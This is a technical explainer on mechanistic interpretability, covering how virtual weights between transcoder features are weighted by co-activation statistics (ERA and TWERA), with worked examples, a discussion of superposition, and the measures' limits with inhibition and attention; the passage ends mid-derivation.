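# Weighting feature-to-feature connections by co-activation: expected residual attribution and its target-weighted form

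## Transcoder features and the fixed weights between them

Expected residual attribution (ERA) and target-weighted expected residual attribution (TWERA) measure how strongly one internal unit of a language model drives another. They are used in mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to work out step by step what a trained neural network computes. The virtual weight between two units stays the same whatever text the model processes, and both measures multiply it by statistics of how the two units behave over a large body of text. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025), from the AI company Anthropic, introduced TWERA and adopted ERA from *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda, 2024).

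### The residual stream

Language models are transformers, networks that process text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words). For each token the model keeps a vector, a list of 768 numbers in the case of the small model GPT2-small, and passes it through a stack of layers. Each layer has an attention part, which moves information from one token to another, and an MLP (multilayer perceptron), which works on each token separately. Neither part overwrites the vector. Each adds its output to it:

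$$x_{\text{mid}} = x_{\text{pre}} + \text{attention}(x_{\text{pre}}), \qquad x_{\text{next}} = x_{\text{mid}} + \text{MLP}(x_{\text{mid}})$$

At any depth, a token's vector is the sum of its initial embedding and everything the earlier layers have added. This sum is called the residual stream. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes it as a communication channel that does no processing of its own. Every layer reads from it with a matrix multiplication and writes to it by addition, so multiplying an earlier layer's write matrix by a later layer's read matrix gives a direct weight between the two, however many layers lie in between. These products are the original virtual weights.

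### Features and transcoders

Most neurons in an MLP are hard to label because a single neuron tends to fire on several unrelated things. Interpretability researchers therefore train a second network to do the same job as the MLP with more units, only a few of which fire at a time. They call the new units features. Ideally, each feature has one meaning. A feature's activation is a non-negative number that measures how strongly it fires on a token, and it is exactly zero on most tokens.

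The second network is a transcoder. On an input $x$ from the residual stream it computes

$$a = \text{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \text{TC}(x) = W_{\text{dec}}\,a + b_{\text{dec}}$$

where ReLU replaces negative numbers by zero, $a$ is the list of feature activations and the two $b$ terms are learned constants. Each feature owns one row of $W_{\text{enc}}$, its encoder vector, and one column of $W_{\text{dec}}$, its decoder vector. The dot product of the encoder vector with $x$ determines how strongly the feature fires. The transcoder then scales the decoder vector by that amount and adds up the scaled vectors of all the active features. Training minimises the squared difference between this sum and the real MLP's output, plus a penalty on the total activation, which drives most features to zero on any given token.

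Dunefsky and colleagues trained a transcoder on layer 15 of Pythia-410M, an open research model. The transcoder has 32,768 features for a residual stream of 1,024 dimensions, and about 44 of them are active on an average token. To check whether the features were interpretable, the researchers looked at the text that most strongly activated 50 random transcoder features and 50 features from a sparse autoencoder, a similar network that learns to reproduce its own input. They did not know which network each feature came from. They judged 41 of the transcoder features interpretable, against 38 of the autoencoder features.

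A transcoder feature may not represent anything that was hard to find in the neurons, though. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) includes a case study of how a model predicts the word "red". In it, some transcoder features replace several active neurons, but a combination of four neurons approximately reproduces the features' decoder vectors.

### Splitting a contribution into two factors

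A source feature $i$ in one layer and a target feature $j$ in a later layer have activations $a_i$ and $a_j$ on a given token. The source's decoder vector is $d_i$, and the target's encoder vector is $e_j$. Dunefsky and colleagues derive how much the source adds to the target's input.

The target's activation is $\text{ReLU}(e_j \cdot x + b_j)$. Suppose the target is active. Then the ReLU changes nothing, and apart from the constant $b_j$ the activation is simply $e_j \cdot x$. Since $x$ is a sum of earlier outputs, $e_j \cdot x$ splits into one term for each of them, and one of those terms comes from the MLP in the source's layer. Now replace that MLP by its transcoder, whose output is a constant plus the sum of $a_i d_i$ over all its features. The term splits again, and the share of feature $i$ is

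$$a_i \,(d_i \cdot e_j) = a_i V_{ij}$$

The virtual weight between source feature $i$ and target feature $j$ is the dot product $V_{ij} = d_i \cdot e_j$. It is fixed after training, so computing it from the two vectors does not require running the model. Multiplying it by the source's activation $a_i$, which depends on the input, gives the residual attribution $a_i V_{ij}$. With a virtual weight of 0.5, a source with activation 4 adds 2 to the target's input, and an inactive source adds nothing.

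The split is exact only if the transcoder is a good copy of the MLP and the target is active. It also requires a linear treatment of layer normalisation, the nonlinear rescaling of the vector before each sublayer. Dunefsky and colleagues approximate this rescaling as multiplication by a constant, which they estimate from the vector's length before and after.

Sparse autoencoders don't allow this split, because the path from a feature before an MLP to one after it runs through the neurons, and how much each neuron passes on depends on the input. The strength of the connection therefore varies from one text to the next. Dunefsky and colleagues give the example of a feature for Polish surnames. An experiment on one sentence may show that this feature affects a later one, but not whether English surnames would have the same effect or whether Polish surnames always do.

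Fixed weights can be used to answer that kind of question for all inputs at once. In a closely related calculation, the researchers computed the dot product of a first-layer feature's encoder vector in GPT2-small with the embedding of every token in the vocabulary. The highest-scoring tokens were "oglu", "owsky", "zyk", "chenko" and "kowski". From these tokens alone, one can guess that the feature responds to surnames, mostly Polish ones.

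### Cross-layer transcoders

An ordinary transcoder covers one layer. Ameisen and colleagues use a cross-layer transcoder (CLT), in which a feature still reads the residual stream at a single layer but has a separate decoder vector for the MLP output of that layer and of every later one. The reconstruction of the MLP output at layer $\ell$ is therefore a sum over all the layers up to it:

$$\hat{y}^{\,\ell} = \sum_{\ell' \le \ell} W_{\text{dec}}^{\ell' \to \ell}\, a^{\ell'}$$

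"Circuit Tracing" uses cross-layer transcoders (CLTs) with a JumpReLU in place of the ReLU. A JumpReLU outputs zero below a learned threshold and passes larger values through unchanged. The cross-layer design shortens the chains of features a researcher has to follow. On the analogy prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", per-layer transcoders gave a seven-step path of Copenhagen features, each amplifying the next, and the CLT collapsed them into features in layer 1. The drawback is that the CLT's causal structure differs from that of the underlying model. The paper's largest CLT for an 18-layer research model has 10 million features, of which 88 are active on an average token. Its largest for Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial Anthropic model, has 30 million, with 235 active.

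A CLT feature may have written to the stream several times before the target reads it, so the virtual weight has to add up those writes. If the source reads at layer $\ell_i$ and the target at layer $\ell_j$,

$$V_{ij} = \Big(\sum_{\ell_i \le \ell < \ell_j} d_i^{\,\ell}\Big) \cdot e_j$$

where $d_i^{\,\ell}$ is the source's decoder vector for layer $\ell$. For a source at layer 3 and a target at layer 6, the sum takes in the decoders for layers 3, 4 and 5. The decoder for layer 6 comes too late, because the target reads the stream before the MLP of its own layer writes. With per-layer transcoders there is only one decoder vector to sum, and the formula reduces to $d_i \cdot e_j$.

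### Three routes from source to target

The virtual weight covers one of the ways in which a source feature can influence a target. Ameisen and colleagues distinguish three:

- Directly through the residual stream. The source writes and the target reads, on the same token. The effect is the source's activation times the virtual weight.
- Through attention. The source writes, one or more attention heads copy what it wrote (often to another token), and the target reads the copy.
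- Through other features. The source changes the activation of some feature in between, which in turn acts on the target.

The attention route also includes a matrix that is fixed after training, the output-value (OV) matrix, which an attention head uses to transform what it copies. One can multiply this matrix between the decoder and encoder vectors. But how much the head copies, and from which token, depends on the attention pattern, which changes with every prompt. Researchers usually freeze the pattern at its values on one prompt, which makes this route linear too. Ameisen and colleagues do this for their attribution graphs, which map the features behind one output on one prompt. Each edge in such a graph is the sum of the residual and attention contributions. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) builds its feature circuits with the same algorithm. Virtual weights, ERA and TWERA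 all leave out attention.

### Why unrelated features get non-zero weights

Two unrelated features can have a nonzero virtual weight because the residual stream has too few dimensions to give each feature its own. Neurons alone far outnumber the dimensions. Elhage and colleagues estimate that at layer 25 of a 50-layer transformer, the earlier layers have 100 times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions. Models store more features than they have dimensions through superposition, representing them as directions that are nearly but not quite at right angles.

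Suppose three source features have decoder vectors A, B and C, each of length 1, that lie in a plane 120 degrees apart. The later layer has three target features, each meant to pick up only its matching source, so each target's encoder vector is the same as that source's decoder vector. The intended weights are 1 between matching features and 0 everywhere else. But the dot product of two unit vectors 120 degrees apart is −½, so every source also pushes down the other two targets. No rearrangement of the vectors removes all of the unwanted weights, because a plane has room for only two directions at right angles.

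Add a fourth feature, D, pointing exactly opposite to C. It lies 60 degrees from both A and B, and the virtual weights become:

| | Target A | Target B | Target C | Target D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source A | 1 | −½ | −½ | ½ |
| Source B | −½ | 1 | −½ | ½ |
| Source C | −½ | −½ | 1 | −1 |
| Source D | ½ | ½ | −1 | 1 |

If each target has a constant of −1 and source A fires alone at 2, target A receives 2 − 1 = 1 and fires. Target D receives 1 − 1 = 0 and stays silent, as do B and C, whose inputs are negative, so the unintended weights cause no errors. If sources A and B both fire at 2, targets A and B each receive 2 − 1 − 1 = 0 and stay silent, while target D receives 1 + 1 − 1 = 1 and fires, although source D is off. Sharing dimensions therefore works as long as features seldom fire together.

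Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, found the same trade-off in small networks trained to represent many features in few dimensions. When features are rare enough, the networks represent extra ones, because the ReLU removes negative interference and a negative constant cancels small positive interference. Four features fit better than they do in the table when arranged as two pairs of opposite arrows at right angles, which makes every unintended weight 0 or −1. Training favoured such opposite pairs over a wide range of conditions. Five features in two dimensions formed a pentagon, where each arrow, if all have length 1, has a weight of about +0.31 to each neighbour and −0.81 to the other two.

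The same thing happens in any number of dimensions. A table of virtual weights comes from multiplying vectors of the residual stream's length, so its rank (the number of independent rows) cannot exceed that length. In the table above, row D is the negative of row C, and row B is row D minus row A, which leaves two independent rows. The intended table, with ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere, has four. For unit vectors that far outnumber the $m$ dimensions they share, *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (2025) gives a lower bound on their overlap that approaches $\sqrt{1/m}$, or about 0.036 for GPT2-small. A single GPT2-small transcoder has 24,576 features, and if their directions were random, the largest overlap with a given encoder vector would be roughly four times as big. Actual virtual weights also grow with the lengths of the vectors.

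Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025), in *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, describe weight superposition. When the features on both sides of a connection share dimensions, the weights between them must share dimensions too. *Matryoshka attribution* (2026) also points out that finding features free of superposition does not solve the problem, because the model still passes them through the same narrow residual stream.

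The result is interference weights, which Turner, Wu and Batson (2026) define in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* as interactions through the residual stream that are irrelevant or harmful to the model's behaviour. They trained a one-layer transformer with 256 dimensions and examined the virtual weights that directly connect an input token to the model's prediction of the next one. For the token "IN", the largest of these weights points to "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training data, so the weight cannot encode anything useful about the text.

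The size of a virtual weight is therefore a poor guide to its importance. A positive weight between two features may be among the largest in the model and still never matter on real text, because the source is inactive on every token where the target fires. The feature vectors alone can't show whether this is the case, because they contain no information about which features occur together.

Ameisen and colleagues suggest two ways around this problem. One is to study only the features that are active in a narrow domain. For two-number addition, they kept the features that fired on at least 10 of 10,000 sums. The other is to keep every feature and multiply each virtual weight by statistics of how its source and target fire over a large dataset, as ERA and TWERA do.

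## The two weightings: formulas and a worked example

Ranking a target's sources by virtual weight treats them as if they all fired equally often and equally strongly. A source with a large weight contributes little if it fires less than the others, so the ranking can be misleading on a single input. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024) give an example in their forum post *Transcoders enable fine-grained interpretable circuit analysis for language models*. They computed the virtual weights from all first-layer transcoder features of GPT2-small to one feature in layer 6. Features 16382 and 5468 were among the few sources whose weights stood out, but on one input the three sources that contributed most were features 23899, 16267 and 4328.

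### Expected residual attribution

One remedy is to average each source's residual attribution over a dataset. In the post, Dunefsky and colleagues did this to find out how good a guide the virtual weights alone are. They ranked the features of an earlier transcoder twice for the same target, once by virtual weight and once by average attribution. They then measured how many features the top of one list shared with the top of the other:

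| Target and sources | Shared in top 10 | Shared in top 20 | Shared in top 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature 12450 in layer 5, sources in layer 0 | 60% | 50% | 44% |
| Feature 89 in layer 8, sources in layer 2 | 30% | 25% | 14% |

Two random lists of 50 out of 24,576 features would share about 0.2% of their entries, so the virtual weights carry information about the average. For the layer-8 target, though, 43 of the 50 sources with the largest weights are missing from the other top 50. Based on this test, the post calls the virtual weights a decent estimator, which seems generous for the layer-8 target. Two targets are too few to tell which result is typical.

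The attribution in the post has no condition on the target. Its average is

$$\mathbb{E}[a_i]\,V_{ij}$$

where $\mathbb{E}$ is the mean over all tokens in the dataset. This corrects for how often and how strongly the source fires, but it contains nothing about when the target fires. A source that is active only where the target is silent keeps its full score.

ERA adds the missing condition. Ameisen and colleagues define it as

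$$V_{ij}^{\text{ERA}} = \mathbb{E}\big[\mathbb{1}(a_j > 0)\,a_i V_{ij}\big] = \mathbb{E}\big[\mathbb{1}(a_j > 0)\,a_i\big]\,V_{ij}$$

The indicator $\mathbb{1}(a_j > 0)$ is 1 on tokens where the target is active and 0 elsewhere. The virtual weight is the same on every token, so it can move outside the average. The indicator matches the derivation by Dunefsky and colleagues, which holds only where the target is active.

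ERA is close to the residual part of the edge between the two features, averaged over attribution graphs for many prompts.

Dividing ERA by the fraction of tokens on which the target is active gives the conditional ERA:

$$V_{ij}^{\text{cond}} = \frac{V_{ij}^{\text{ERA}}}{P(a_j > 0)} = \mathbb{E}[a_i \mid a_j > 0]\,V_{ij}$$

Conditional ERA is the average amount that the source adds to the target's input on the tokens where the target fires. It can be much larger than ERA. In the 10-million-feature CLT for the 18-layer model, an average of 88 features are active on each token, so a typical feature fires on about one token in 114,000. For a target that rare, ERA is about 114,000 times smaller than conditional ERA.

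### Target-weighted expected residual attribution

ERA gives equal weight to every token on which the target fires, whether the target's activation is 0.1 or 10. Ameisen and colleagues consider this a problem because weak activations are often polysemantic, meaning they occur on a mixture of unrelated things. The forum post by Dunefsky and colleagues contains a milder example. Feature 355 in layer 8 of GPT2-small fires most strongly on semicolons between references in academic citations, reaching 11.91 on one of its top examples. At lower strengths it also seems to fire on semicolons in ordinary parentheses. A researcher who wants to know what drives the citation feature would want the citation tokens to count for more.

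TWERA therefore weights each token by the target's activation:

$$V_{ij}^{\text{TWERA}} = \frac{\mathbb{E}[a_i a_j]}{\mathbb{E}[a_j]}\,V_{ij}$$

If the citation feature fires at 12 on a citation and at 1 on some other semicolon, the citation counts twelve times as much.

The fraction in the formula is a weighted average of the source's activation. Each token $t$ gets the weight $a_j(t)$ divided by the sum of the target's activations over the dataset, and these weights add up to 1. Conditional ERA has the same structure, except that it gives equal weight to each token on which the target is active. TWERA and conditional ERA are therefore on the same scale, and they coincide if the target always fires at the same strength. Otherwise they differ by a term that depends on how the two activations vary together among the target's active tokens:

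$$V_{ij}^{\text{TWERA}} = V_{ij}^{\text{cond}} + V_{ij}\,\frac{\text{Cov}(a_i, a_j \mid a_j > 0)}{\mathbb{E}[a_j \mid a_j > 0]}$$

TWERA is larger in magnitude than conditional ERA for a source that fires more strongly when the target does, and smaller for a source that fires mostly on tokens where the target fires weakly.

Olah and colleagues explain the reasoning behind the two measures informally. A weight is likely to be real under expected attribution if its average effect is big, and under target weighting if it has "big effects on big things". They also list two simpler criteria, the size of the raw weight and how often the weight has any effect.

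### One pass over the data

In both formulas the average involves only activations, so one run through the dataset is enough for every pair of features. *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* describes this kind of pass for a related score, using about 537 million tokens. The procedure for ERA and TWERA is short:

1. Run the model on a token and list the active features.
2. For each active target $j$, add 1 to a count $n_j$ and add $a_j$ to a total $S_j$.
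3. For each pair of active features $i$ and $j$, add $a_i$ to a total $A_{ij}$ and add $a_i a_j$ to a total $B_{ij}$.
4. After the last of the $N$ tokens, multiply by the virtual weights:

$$V_{ij}^{\text{ERA}} = V_{ij}\frac{A_{ij}}{N}, \qquad V_{ij}^{\text{cond}} = V_{ij}\frac{A_{ij}}{n_j}, \qquad V_{ij}^{\text{TWERA}} = V_{ij}\frac{B_{ij}}{S_j}$$

Several machines can each process a different part of the dataset, because their totals simply add.

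Sparsity keeps the computation small. If exactly 88 features are active on each token, they form about 3,800 pairs. Ten million features form about 5 × 10¹³ possible pairs, so fewer than one pair in 10,000 would be active together anywhere in a million tokens. All the others score exactly zero, although some of them might be active together in a larger or different dataset. A full table with one total per pair would take about 200 terabytes at four bytes per number, but most of its entries would be zero. A researcher interested in a single target needs only that target's row, which has 10 million entries.

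### Ten tokens and five sources

A dataset of ten tokens can illustrate the formulas. Five sources, S1 to S5, feed one target. The target sums each source's activation times its virtual weight, subtracts 3 and applies a ReLU.

- S1 has a virtual weight of 0.5. It fires at 12 on token 1 and at 10 on tokens 5 and 6.
- S2 also has a virtual weight of 0.5. It fires at 6 on token 2.
- S3 has a virtual weight of 0.1 and fires at 10 on every token.
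- S4 has a virtual weight of 2.0. It fires at 0.5 on tokens 3 and 4.
- S5 has a virtual weight of −1.5. It fires at 4 on tokens 5 and 6.

The residual attributions are then:

| Token | S1 | S2 | S3 | S4 | S5 | Sum | Target's activation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 7 | 4 |
| 2 | 0 | 3 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 4 | 1 |
| 3 and 4 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| 5 and 6 | 5 | 0 | 1 | 0 | −6 | 0 | 0 |
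| 7 to 10 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The target fires on tokens 1 and 2 only, so $P(a_j > 0)$ is 0.2 and $\mathbb{E}[a_j]$ is (4 + 1)/10 = 0.5.

S1 has activations of 12 and 0 on the two tokens where the target fires. Their sum divided by ten tokens is 1.2, and multiplying by the virtual weight of 0.5 gives an ERA of 0.6. S1's activations of 10 on tokens 5 and 6 do not count because the target is inactive there. For TWERA, the product of the S1 and target activations is 12 × 4 = 48 on token 1 and zero on the others, so the average product is 4.8. Dividing by the target's average activation of 0.5 gives 9.6, and multiplying by the virtual weight gives a TWERA of 4.8.

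The same steps for the other sources yield:

| Source | Virtual weight | ERA | Conditional ERA | TWERA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| S1 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 3.0 | 4.8 |
| S2 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 1.5 | 0.6 |
| S3 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| S4 | 2.0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| S5 | −1.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Sum | | 1.1 | 5.5 | 6.4 |

Ranked by the size of the virtual weight, S4 comes first, then S5, then S1 and S2 tied, and S3 last. Both weightings give S4 and S5 a score of zero because neither source is ever active together with the target. This seems right for S4, which adds only 1 to the target's input on two tokens where the target stays well below its threshold. S5, however, scores zero because it keeps the target silent on tokens 5 and 6.

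Among the three remaining sources, ERA keeps the raw order but breaks the tie between S1 and S2, because S1 fires twice as strongly on its token as S2 does on its own. TWERA also ranks S1 first, but S1 scores eight times as much as S2, compared with twice as much under ERA. S2 has five times the virtual weight of S3, yet TWERA ranks S3 higher because token 1 carries four fifths of the target's total activation. S2 is inactive on that token, while S3 is active on both.

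That reversal depends on the target's activation function. The ReLU target subtracts 3, which turns inputs of 7 and 4 into activations of 4 and 1. Given the same input from the sources, a JumpReLU target with a threshold of 3 and no constant would fire on the same two tokens, but with activations of 7 and 4. The ERAs would stay the same, because ERA depends on whether the target is active, not on how strongly. The TWERAs of S1, S2 and S3 would become about 3.8, 1.1 and 1.0, which puts S2 back above S3.

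### Checking the sums

The scores of all the sources should add up to something meaningful, and they do. On a token where the target is active, its activation equals the sum of the residual attributions plus the target's constant, here −3. Averaging both sides over the target's active tokens gives

$$\sum_i V_{ij}^{\text{cond}} + b_j = \mathbb{E}[a_j \mid a_j > 0]$$

The conditional ERAs in the table add up to 5.5. Subtracting 3 leaves 2.5, which is the mean of the target's two non-zero activations, 4 and 1.

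For TWERA, multiply both sides by the target's activation before averaging, then divide by $\mathbb{E}[a_j]$. Tokens where the target is silent drop out, because their weight is zero:

$$\sum_i V_{ij}^{\text{TWERA}} + b_j = \frac{\mathbb{E}[a_j^2]}{\mathbb{E}[a_j]}$$

The TWERAs add up to 6.4, and 6.4 − 3 = 3.4. The target's squared activations add up to 17 and its activations to 5, and 17/5 is also 3.4. This is the target's average activation when stronger activations count for more, which is why it is higher than 2.5.

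The same rule holds for plain ERA, with the constant scaled down. The constant contributes −3 on a fifth of the tokens, or −0.6 on average. Adding this to the sum of the ERAs, 1.1, gives 0.5, the target's mean activation over all ten tokens.

Dividing a score by the sum of the scores gives the source's share of the total input. S1's share is 55% by ERA and 75% by TWERA. In a real transformer, such shares need more care, because the feature scores account for only part of the total. The target also receives input from the token embedding, attention and the part of each MLP's output that the transcoders fail to reproduce. Negative scores can also cancel positive ones, so a single source's share may exceed 100%.

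### Sources that are always on

By the definition of covariance, $\mathbb{E}[a_i a_j]$ equals $\mathbb{E}[a_i]\,\mathbb{E}[a_j] + \text{Cov}(a_i, a_j)$. Substituting this into the formula for TWERA gives

$$V_{ij}^{\text{TWERA}} = V_{ij}\left(\mathbb{E}[a_i] + \frac{\text{Cov}(a_i, a_j)}{\mathbb{E}[a_j]}\right)$$

The first term, $V_{ij}\,\mathbb{E}[a_i]$, is the unconditional average attribution from the forum post. The second corrects it for the tendency of the two features to fire together or apart. In the example, the two terms are:

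| Source | Mean term | Covariance term | TWERA |
|---|---|---|---|
| S1 | 1.6 | 3.2 | 4.8 |
| S2 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| S3 | 1.0 | 0 | 1.0 |
| S4 | 0.2 | −0.2 | 0 |
| S5 | −1.2 | 1.2 | 0 |

S4 and S5 never fire together with the target, so their covariance term exactly cancels their mean term. For S3, the covariance term is zero because S3 fires at the same strength on every token, so its TWERA is its average activation times its virtual weight.

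The same holds for any source whose activation is statistically independent of the target's. TWERA and conditional ERA both multiply such a source's virtual weight by its average activation, so neither removes it. If the source fires on one token in 100,000, that average is close to zero and the connection nearly disappears. If it fires on most tokens, the average is large, and the source keeps a substantial score for every target to which it has a sizeable virtual weight, even if the two features are unrelated.

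It isn't obvious that a better measure would remove S3. S3 contributes 1 on all ten tokens, which acts like changing the target's constant from −3 to −2, so it doesn't explain why the target fires on tokens 1 and 2 rather than on the others. But without S3, the target would receive only 3 on token 2 and would not fire.

Keeping only the covariance term would remove S3, but it would also give S4 a score of −0.2 despite its positive weight and give S5, an inhibitor, a score of +1.2.

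### Comparing connections to different targets

All the sources of one target share the same $P(a_j > 0)$, so ERA and conditional ERA rank them in the same order. In the example, each conditional ERA is five times the ERA. The choice between them matters only when comparing across targets, such as when ranking everything that one source influences.

Suppose a source fires on one token in 10,000, always at strength 10. Target A fires on one token in 100, including all of the source's tokens. Target B fires on exactly the same tokens as the source. The virtual weight is 0.6 to target A and 0.5 to target B. Each target fires at a fixed strength, so its TWERA equals its conditional ERA.

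| | Target A | Target B |
|---|---|---|
| Virtual weight | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| ERA | 0.0006 | 0.0005 |
| Conditional ERA and TWERA | 0.06 | 5 |

ERA ranks target A slightly above target B because the source adds 6 to target A's input on each shared token and only 5 to target B's. TWERA ranks target B far above target A because the source is active whenever target B fires, but on only 1% of the tokens where target A fires. Other sources must account for the rest of target A's activity.

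ERA is better for measuring how much a connection does over the whole dataset, while conditional ERA or TWERA is better for explaining why a particular feature fires. The choice matters when discarding connections below a cutoff. A single ERA cutoff for the whole model could remove every input to a feature that fires on one token in ten million, including inputs it needs to fire.

If we added ten more tokens to the example, all with the target inactive, every ERA would halve. The conditional ERAs and TWERAs would not change, because the total number of tokens cancels out of their formulas.

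### Signs, zeros and units

Both weightings multiply the virtual weight by an average of non-negative numbers, so neither can flip its sign. A weight of zero stays zero however often the two features fire together, but a very small weight can get a high score if the source activates strongly enough, as in the case of S3. The multiplier in TWERA is a weighted average of the source's activation, so it cannot exceed the source's largest activation.

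For a non-zero weight, the score is zero only if the two features are never active on the same token. If two unrelated features occasionally fire together, the interference weight between them therefore has a non-zero score under both measures. The score may be small because the overlap is rare. Both measure what the connection adds to the target's input, regardless of whether that improves the model's predictions.

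The measures also remove an arbitrary choice of units. Doubling a source's encoder vector, along with its constant or threshold, doubles its activation on every token. Halving its decoder vectors then restores the original output. The transcoder behaves as before, but all the virtual weights from this source are half as large. The two main objectives in training a CLT do not determine the scale. The reconstruction error is the same in both versions, and so is the sparsity penalty of Ameisen and colleagues, which depends only on the product of a feature's activation and the length of its decoder vectors.

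Raw virtual weights from different sources are therefore not directly comparable. S4 ranks first by raw weight, with a weight of 2.0 and an activation of 0.5. If it were rescaled to a weight of 0.1 and an activation of 10, its effect would be the same, but it would tie with S3 for last place. ERA and TWERA use the product of the source's activation and the virtual weight, so the scale cancels and both scores stay the same.

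The target's scale does not cancel. Doubling the target's encoder vector, constant and threshold doubles its activation and all the virtual weights that lead to it. The averages $\mathbb{E}[\mathbb{1}(a_j > 0)\,a_i]$ and $\mathbb{E}[a_i a_j]/\mathbb{E}[a_j]$ do not change, so every ERA and TWERA for this target doubles. Its sources keep their order, but its connections move up in any ranking that mixes several targets. Dividing each TWERA by $\mathbb{E}[a_j^2]/\mathbb{E}[a_j]$ would cancel the target's scale as well. In the example, dividing by 3.4 gives about 1.41 for S1, 0.18 for S2 and 0.29 for S3. These add up to 1.88, and the constant, also divided by 3.4, contributes −0.88, which brings the total to 1.

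## What both weightings leave out: inhibition, thresholds and attention

ERA and TWERA give S5, the inhibitor in the ten-token example, a score of zero because it silences its target completely.

### Strong inhibitors disappear

Weaker inhibitors do get a score. Suppose S5 still fires at 4 on tokens 5 and 6 but has a different virtual weight. Without S5, the target would receive an input of 6 on each of these tokens and fire at 3.

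| Virtual weight of S5 | Target's activation on tokens 5 and 6 | ERA | TWERA |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.25 | 2 | −0.2 | −0.44 |
| −0.5 | 1 | −0.4 | −0.57 |
| −0.7 | 0.2 | −0.56 | −0.21 |
| −0.75 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| −1.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

As an inhibitor gets stronger, its ERA grows in magnitude until the target stops activating, and then drops from almost −0.6 to zero. Its TWERA starts shrinking earlier, because TWERA weights each token by the target's activation, which the inhibitor reduces. An inhibitor that removes a third of the target's activation gets twice the TWERA of one that removes nearly all of it.

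Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge that TWERA, like attribution in general, handles inhibition poorly. They give an example from Claude 3.5 Haiku, in which features for known entities suppress "can't answer" features. To explain why the model makes up an answer about someone it doesn't know, a researcher has to find out what switched the "can't answer" features off. Attribution graphs leave out inactive features by default, so the researchers found the suppressed ones by comparing prompts about Michael Jordan and the invented "Michael Batkin". Global weights cover every pair of features, but the researchers point out that filtering them by co-occurrence loses the connections in which one feature consistently prevents another from firing.

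A better average of the same two activations would not help. Suppose S1 no longer fires on tokens 5 and 6. The target would then receive only 1 from S3 and stay inactive with or without S5. S5 no longer matters, but its activations and the target's are unchanged on all ten tokens. Any score that depends only on the virtual weight and these two activations therefore gives S5 the same value whether or not it is suppressing the target. Telling the two cases apart requires knowing how far the target's input lies below its threshold.

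This complicates the search for interference weights. Ameisen and colleagues call a connection "unused" if its two features never co-activate in their sample, but they caution that a strong negative weight might itself prevent the co-activation. In their data, large negative weights are much rarer among co-active pairs than among all pairs. They don't find this surprising, since it would happen even without interference. Large positive weights between features that never co-activate are better evidence of interference, because an excitatory connection can't prevent its target from activating.

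### The counterfactual effect

One can instead remove a connection, apply the threshold again and see how the target's activation changes. Let $h_j$ be the target's input including its constant, so that $a_j = \text{ReLU}(h_j)$. The counterfactual effect of source $i$ on one token is

$$\Delta_{ij} = a_j - \text{ReLU}(h_j - a_i V_{ij})$$

*Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* uses this formula with a JumpReLU as part of its score for weights into transcoder features. In that model, negative weights from other whitespace tokens help inhibit a feature that fires on newlines.

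In the ten-token example, removing each source has the following effect:

| Source | Tokens where the target changes | Activation with the source | Activation without it | Average effect over ten tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| S1 | 1 | 4 | 0 | 0.4 |
| S2 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0.1 |
| S3 | 1 and 2 | 4 and 1 | 3 and 0 | 0.2 |
| S4 | none | | | 0 |
| S5 | 5 and 6 | 0 and 0 | 3 and 3 | −0.6 |

S5 now has the largest effect of the five, with the correct sign. S4 stays at zero, as it should.

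S1 and S2 score lower than their ERAs of 0.6 and 0.3. On token 1, S1 adds 6 to the target's input, but the target's activation is only 4. Removing 4 units of S1's contribution brings the target to zero, and removing the other 2 changes nothing, but ERA counts all 6. For a ReLU target, ERA can overstate an excitatory source's effect in this way but never understate it.

With a JumpReLU, a source's contribution can overstate or understate the effect of removing it. For example, if the target has a threshold of 3 and no constant, it fires at 7 on token 1. Without S1 its input is 1, which the JumpReLU sets to 0 because it is below the threshold, so the activation falls by 7 although S1 contributed only 6.

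Counterfactual effects cannot serve as shares of a total, as ERA and TWERA can, because they do not add up to the target's activation. On token 1, S1 has an effect of 4 and S3 an effect of 1, but the target's activation is 4. The formula also removes only one connection at a time, so it misses redundant inhibitors. If a second source did exactly what S5 does, removing either one alone would leave the target inactive, and both would score zero.

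The main drawback of the counterfactual effect is that it takes more computation. ERA and TWERA need the virtual weight only once, after the pass over the data. In the counterfactual effect, the weight is inside the ReLU, so the computation needs it on every token. For example, doubling the weight of S5 from −0.75 to −1.5 leaves the effect at −0.6, so no single statistic can be multiplied by the weight to give the correct effect in both cases.

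Including inactive targets, which may have been suppressed, also requires more pairs. Tokens where the source is inactive can be skipped, because the source has no effect there. The tiny model has 4,096 features, and each token supplies two direct inputs to them, its identity and its position, which makes 8,192 pairs per token. The 10-million-feature CLT has 88 active features per token. If features are spread evenly over the layers, an average source has about 5 million possible targets, which makes about 440 million pairs per token, compared with about 3,800 for ERA.

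### Routes through attention

The counterfactual effect repairs the treatment of thresholds, but like ERA and TWERA it covers only the direct route through the residual stream. A source can also reach a target on a later token if an attention head copies what it wrote. Dunefsky and colleagues derive the contribution of a head. For a source on token $s$ and a target on token $t$, the part that passes through head $h$ is

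$$a_i(s)\;A^h(s \to t)\;\big(e_j \cdot W_{OV}^h\, d_i\big)$$

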